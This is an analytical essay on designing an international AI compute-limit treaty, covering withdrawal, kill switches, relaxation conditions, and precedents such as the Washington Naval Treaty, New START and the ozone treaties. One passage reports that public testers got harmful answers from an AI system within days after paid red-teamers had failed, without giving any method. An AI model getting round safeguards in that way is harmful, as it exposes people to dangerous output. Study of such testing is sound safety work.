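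When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. In 2004, the UN panel that proposed reforms to NPT withdrawal also concluded that a state facing a threat that is not imminent should take its case to the Council. The later strikes that Scher and colleagues cite show that governments sometimes use force this way, but they don't establish a legal right to do so. The members of an AI agreement could not create that right among themselves, because under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

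Parties to the agreement could consent in advance to some measures on their own territory, such as the seizure of undeclared clusters, but a state that left would probably claim to have withdrawn its consent. Security Council authorization would provide a much firmer legal basis. However, Russia, Britain and France would all have to refrain from vetoing it, and neither the United States nor China would authorize force against itself.

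Scher and colleagues also argue that governments will protect themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it might as well set out when they may act and when they must stop. This is a good reason to write down limits, but it does not make the strikes lawful.

### Would states sign?

A great power has obvious reasons to refuse to let a rival switch off its chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, says that letting the United States track and disable exported chips would be an "enormous transfer of power" and doubts that other countries would accept it. Aarne and Petrie write that if a country's armed forces came to depend on AI, whoever controlled the AI would in effect control the country. Weaker measures also arouse suspicion. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, felt it necessary to insist that software checking a chip's location could not turn the chip off.

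One reply is that each side gives up some freedom to leave and gains protection against a sudden departure by the other. That protection makes membership more valuable, which is why the state in the invented example accepted strict terms.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder option, a basic mode in which chips without a valid licence could still do small or previously approved work, so that hospitals and banks would keep running. They concede that this would be very hard to build into early versions. To ease fears of hidden flaws, each bloc could supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results.

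Governments could also abuse a switch in a dispute unrelated to AI, for example by threatening to shut down a rival's data centres during a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan. Mutual switches would discourage this because the victim could retaliate, but in a crisis each side might fear that the other would act first. Permanently disabling a million H100s by mistake would also destroy about $31 billion of hardware, at MIRI's price. Lapsed licences do less damage because other governments can renew them, which is a good reason to prefer licences to permanent switches.

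Neither device affects chips outside the regime. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and nearly all existing chips would have no locks when locked chips first went on sale. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of those older chips and a recall to add locks to some of them. If the world's AI computing power doubled every six months, the rate in Gan's model, unlocked chips would provide only a sixteenth of it after two years. A state using them could still break MIRI's cap easily, but it would probably lose a race against rivals that had unlocked their own chips. This would reassure a government worried about falling behind, but not one that thinks any superintelligence would be fatal.

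The threat of force might also keep states from joining. Scher and colleagues can answer that staying out makes a state no safer, because Article XII also applies to non-members, and that members at least may use their chips under supervision. This answer works for a small country once a strong coalition exists, but it does not help create the coalition, because nobody can carry out the threat until the United States and China have joined. Joining also has a drawback, since a state must promise not to retaliate when another member takes measured action against it.

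Force can also push members out, as the withdrawal bills in Iran's parliament after the strikes of June 2025 suggest.

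## Ending or relaxing the agreement jointly

Finke argues that drafters should make governments more likely to want to be free of an AI agreement because they think the danger has passed, and less likely to want to leave while the danger remains. A government that expects the restrictions to loosen for everyone has less reason to withdraw on its own, since it can get much of what it wants by waiting.

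In the invented example of a state that might one day near the frontier, even a small prospect of this kind changes the decision to join. Under strict exit terms, the state stayed out when membership was worth 10 and joined when it was worth 13. If a safe, shared return to AI development would be worth another 20 to the state, a 15 per cent chance of it adds 3 to the value of membership, which is enough for the state to join. The prospect would not keep a state in the agreement if that state wants to win, because shared development gives nobody a lead.

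### Relaxation and termination

A relaxation condition is a test, agreed in advance, that loosens the restrictions for all parties once it is met. Under a compute limit, meeting the test would raise the limit. A termination condition ends the agreement for good. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, because a high enough limit restrains nobody, and expects members to raise the limit in several steps. Each step would be hard to undo, since lowering the limit would not remove the models trained in the meantime.

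An unchanged limit also loosens as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at the limit would achieve after five years what takes 243 times as much computation today. Their draft treaty would let a technical body test the models that members train within the limit to see whether it needs changing, which might mean lowering it.

Drafters have few examples of joint termination clauses to copy. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Most of the exit provisions cover a state that wants to leave before then.

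### Finke's four tests

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests:

- *Accuracy:* whether the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even though companies will try to meet it regardless and others may try to keep the limits in place.
- *Verifiability:* whether all members can see that somebody has met it.
- *Preservation of sovereignty:* whether a member that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
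- *Precedent:* whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The grades are Finke's qualitative judgments.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
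| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the choice until later | – | – | High | Medium |

With no condition for ending it, the agreement would end only if every party consented. Finke rates the precedent for this as low in the text, although the summary grade is medium. A fixed term is easy to check, but its expiry would not show whether AI has become safer.

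Using incident counts to decide when to relax a compute limit has a similar weakness. One database attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. A year with few incidents under the limit would be weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and anyone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident. If the condition for lifting the limit were a joint AI project, the project would end the race between companies, but any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

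Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option that Finke grades high on accuracy, but it is hard to write a test for it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement or can fully explain its outputs in terms of features that people understand.

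A third possible test is whether paid attackers can make a system produce harmful output. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one system and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Parties that had relaxed the agreement's limit after the first trial would have done so too early.

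### Five years, then a decision

Since nobody can yet write a good preparedness test, Finke recommends putting the limits in force at once and deciding later how to lift them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

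The parties, not the organization, would make the final decision, which protects governments against conditions they find too lax or too strict. However, if both the conditions and the extension need everyone's agreement, one member can end the restraint for all in the fifth year by refusing both. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement is enough. But the group would have to include the United States and China, the two members most able to use a refusal.

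### Preparing for the expiry date

Finke points out that AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse would use its last years to prepare. A compute limit restricts training runs but not construction, so a company could lawfully spend the fifth year building a gigawatt data centre and start a much larger run on the first day after expiry. The last years would in effect be a notice period for every member. Drafters could restrict the preparations too, but inspectors would then have more to check.

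*Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates how abrupt the restart could be. In its scenario, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause and research capacity doubles every year, so after five years developers would have about a thousand times as much computing power and 32 times the research capacity. Gan assumes that, without a pause, AI would take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. With 32 times the research capacity, this would take about one month. An agreement that also capped the number of chips would avoid much of this speedup.

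Members would also have less reason to comply in the last years of a term. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, co-operation depends on the value of future rounds, so players who know which round is the last have little reason to co-operate in it.

The Washington Naval Treaty is an example of governments preparing in this way. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the official series of diplomatic documents Foreign Relations of the United States, lists the limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. Under Article XXIII, it would last until at least 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after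 any power gave notice.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty as early as its terms allowed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios between the navies. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed, so it acted alone. Saito added that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy.

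American officials treated the notice as lawful. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. A telegram in the State Department files advised against penalizing Japan for "something she has a legal right to do". Its sender thought Japan had acted illegally by violating a different treaty, the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

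*Time* reported that the world had long expected Japan's notice. Japanese designers had already started work on the *Yamato* class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons, and the first was under construction by the end of 1937. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The treaty had also required all five powers to meet within a year of any notice. They met, but Japan walked out in January 1936.

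Finke counts the treaty as a relative success, although some parties had violated its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice. It held down the number of battleships for more than a decade. Battleships took years to build, so two years' warning was useful to the other navies. The same warning would be much less useful to governments whose rivals could build a data centre in four months.

### Bargaining over renewal

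New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, had a term of ten years from 5 February 2011. The parties could extend it once, by no more than five years. During 2020, the Trump administration used the approaching expiry to press for a wider deal that would include China and warheads the treaty did not cover. China refused to take part, and talks with Russia on a short extension failed. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Russia to the full five-year extension, which took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have lapsed.

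On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, accusing the United States of non-compliance. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it no longer admitted inspectors or shared data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Its text did not allow a second extension, so the two governments would have needed a new agreement to keep it in force.

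A gap between treaties does not necessarily start a race. START expired in December 2009, fourteen months before New START replaced it, and the United States and Russia behaved much as before. Neither could have gained a decisive lead in that time. A gap of the same length could matter more in AI, because it is twice as long as the lead over China that Finke assumes the United States has.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term. Article X(2) required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period. The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent. Arab states used the occasion to obtain a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and disputes over it contributed to the failure of the 2015 review conference. States without nuclear weapons had their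 greatest leverage over the nuclear powers in 1995, and they gave it up by agreeing to a permanent treaty.

These cases differ most in what happens if the parties fail to agree:

| Agreement | If the parties fail to agree | Who can end or loosen it for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | It continues | Any one power, with two years' notice |
| New START | It ends | Either party, by refusing to extend |
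| NPT, under its original term | A majority decides | A majority, by choosing a limited extension |
| Finke's proposal | It ends after five years | Any party whose consent is necessary |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | It continues | The Executive Council, by consensus |

If an agreement ends by default, members that want to continue it have to make concessions to those that do not, but if it continues by default, the members that want change have to make the concessions. A government that fears being trapped will prefer an agreement that ends by default, while a government that fears a sudden race will prefer one that continues.

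### The ozone treaties

Finke's idea of deciding the conditions later comes from the ozone treaties. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, when the science was still uncertain. It committed them to research and co-operation but imposed no binding cuts in emissions. The Montreal Protocol added the cuts in September 1987. Finke reverses the order for AI, setting restrictions in the first stage and the conditions for lifting them in the second, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

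The Montreal Protocol has a procedure that an AI agreement could copy. Expert panels report on the science and technology at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the limits for substances the protocol already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment that binds every party. In 1987 the parties planned to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

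Any party may leave the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol after four years, on one year's notice, but none has done so. Companies found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, so leaving would have brought little benefit.

The ozone parties used their procedure to tighten limits, whereas the AI body would use it mainly to loosen them. A government outvoted on a stricter limit can protect itself by leaving, but leaving would not protect a government that thinks a looser limit will lead to catastrophe, because the danger would reach it anyway. That government needs a veto over relaxing the limits.

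### MIRI's unlimited agreement

Scher and colleagues give that veto to a few states. Their agreement has unlimited duration, and the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, can amend it by consensus. The technical body may change definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto. Other members may suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. All members may attend a review conference every three years, rather than every five as under the NPT, because AI changes quickly. The conference assesses how the agreement is working but cannot change it.

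This makes the limits hard to weaken under short-term pressure, as the drafters intend. It also means that neither the United States nor China could obtain a higher limit without the other's consent. The country in the lead could refuse for years to preserve its advantage, and the country behind could demand chips or technology in return for agreeing. A government facing such a refusal or demand might then consider withdrawing, even though it would lose its chips.

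Scher and colleagues suggest conditions under which the halt might end. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project would also need to be in place. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions appear in the explanation of the plan, but the articles on revision and duration do not include them.

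Supporters of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's rival proposal, object that MIRI has no real plan for ending the halt. They also argue that MIRI's research restrictions would slow the safety work needed to end it. Under Plan A, as Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Defenders of the MIRI draft reply that its governing body could approve new development once researchers had made a credible case that it was safe. They argue that a detailed test written now would give a false sense of precision, because people would know much more by then. The agreement could therefore end, but two rivals might not accept the same evidence, and without agreed criteria either could always ask for more. Finke's organization would partly address this problem, since it would have to propose criteria by a set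 date.

The two camps also disagree about how long a halt can last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that an indefinite pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race might then resume in worse political conditions. During the pause, the risk of someone secretly developing superintelligence would keep growing. Scher and colleagues answer that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A treaty built for a long halt lets leaders choose a shorter one later.

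Gan's model supports parts of both arguments. Its calibration assumes that a one-year pause, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Extending that assumption to five years lowers the chance to less than 1 per cent, excluding any danger during the pause itself. The result depends entirely on safety research reducing the risk at a steady rate, which Scher and colleagues doubt. But in the same model, co-operation lasts less than three years even if monitoring costs half as much, so a five-year pause might collapse before reducing the risk that far.

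The history of New START suggests that extending a short agreement is difficult, which is a reason to start with a long one. But even an agreement with no end date may not last. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had none, and the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

### Having no withdrawal clause

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the agreement, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty.

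The naval treaty is poor support for this position because any one power could end it for everyone after the minimum term, and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

A better argument for omitting a withdrawal clause starts from Finke's assumption that members comply mainly to protect their reputations. Helfer thinks that a government usually does little damage to its reputation if it follows the exit procedure. Without a clause, the same departure would be a breach, and the government would have to defend it as one. A state also could not give formal notice simply to create a deadline and bargain over it, as North Korea did in 1993.

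If the agreement had no withdrawal clause, a state could still argue under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Drafters who wanted to bar withdrawal would have to do so expressly.

States have left, or tried to leave, treaties that had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations for less than two years, and the Soviet Union left the World Health Organization for about eight. North Korea tried to leave the human rights covenant in 1997 and failed. None of these governments stood to gain a military lead by leaving, so the cases offer little reassurance about a state close to building superintelligence. Such a state could also stay in the agreement and cheat secretly.

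Barring withdrawal is easier to accept if the agreement is short. Under Finke's five-year term, a dissatisfied member could refuse an extension after at most five years. MIRI's agreement has no end date, so the same rule would bind that member until the United States and China both agreed to release it.

The premise that no capable outsider exists could also stop being true within those five years. Members could then deal with the threat by raising the limit together, without anyone leaving. A treaty without a withdrawal clause would need a procedure for this, with a deadline measured in weeks and a rule for when a member refuses. If the limit stayed in place after a refusal, the other members would have to choose between falling behind and breaking the treaty. If the limit rose automatically once inspectors had confirmed the outsider's data centre, no member could block the response, but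 a member that wanted a higher limit would have a reason to help an outsider build a data centre.
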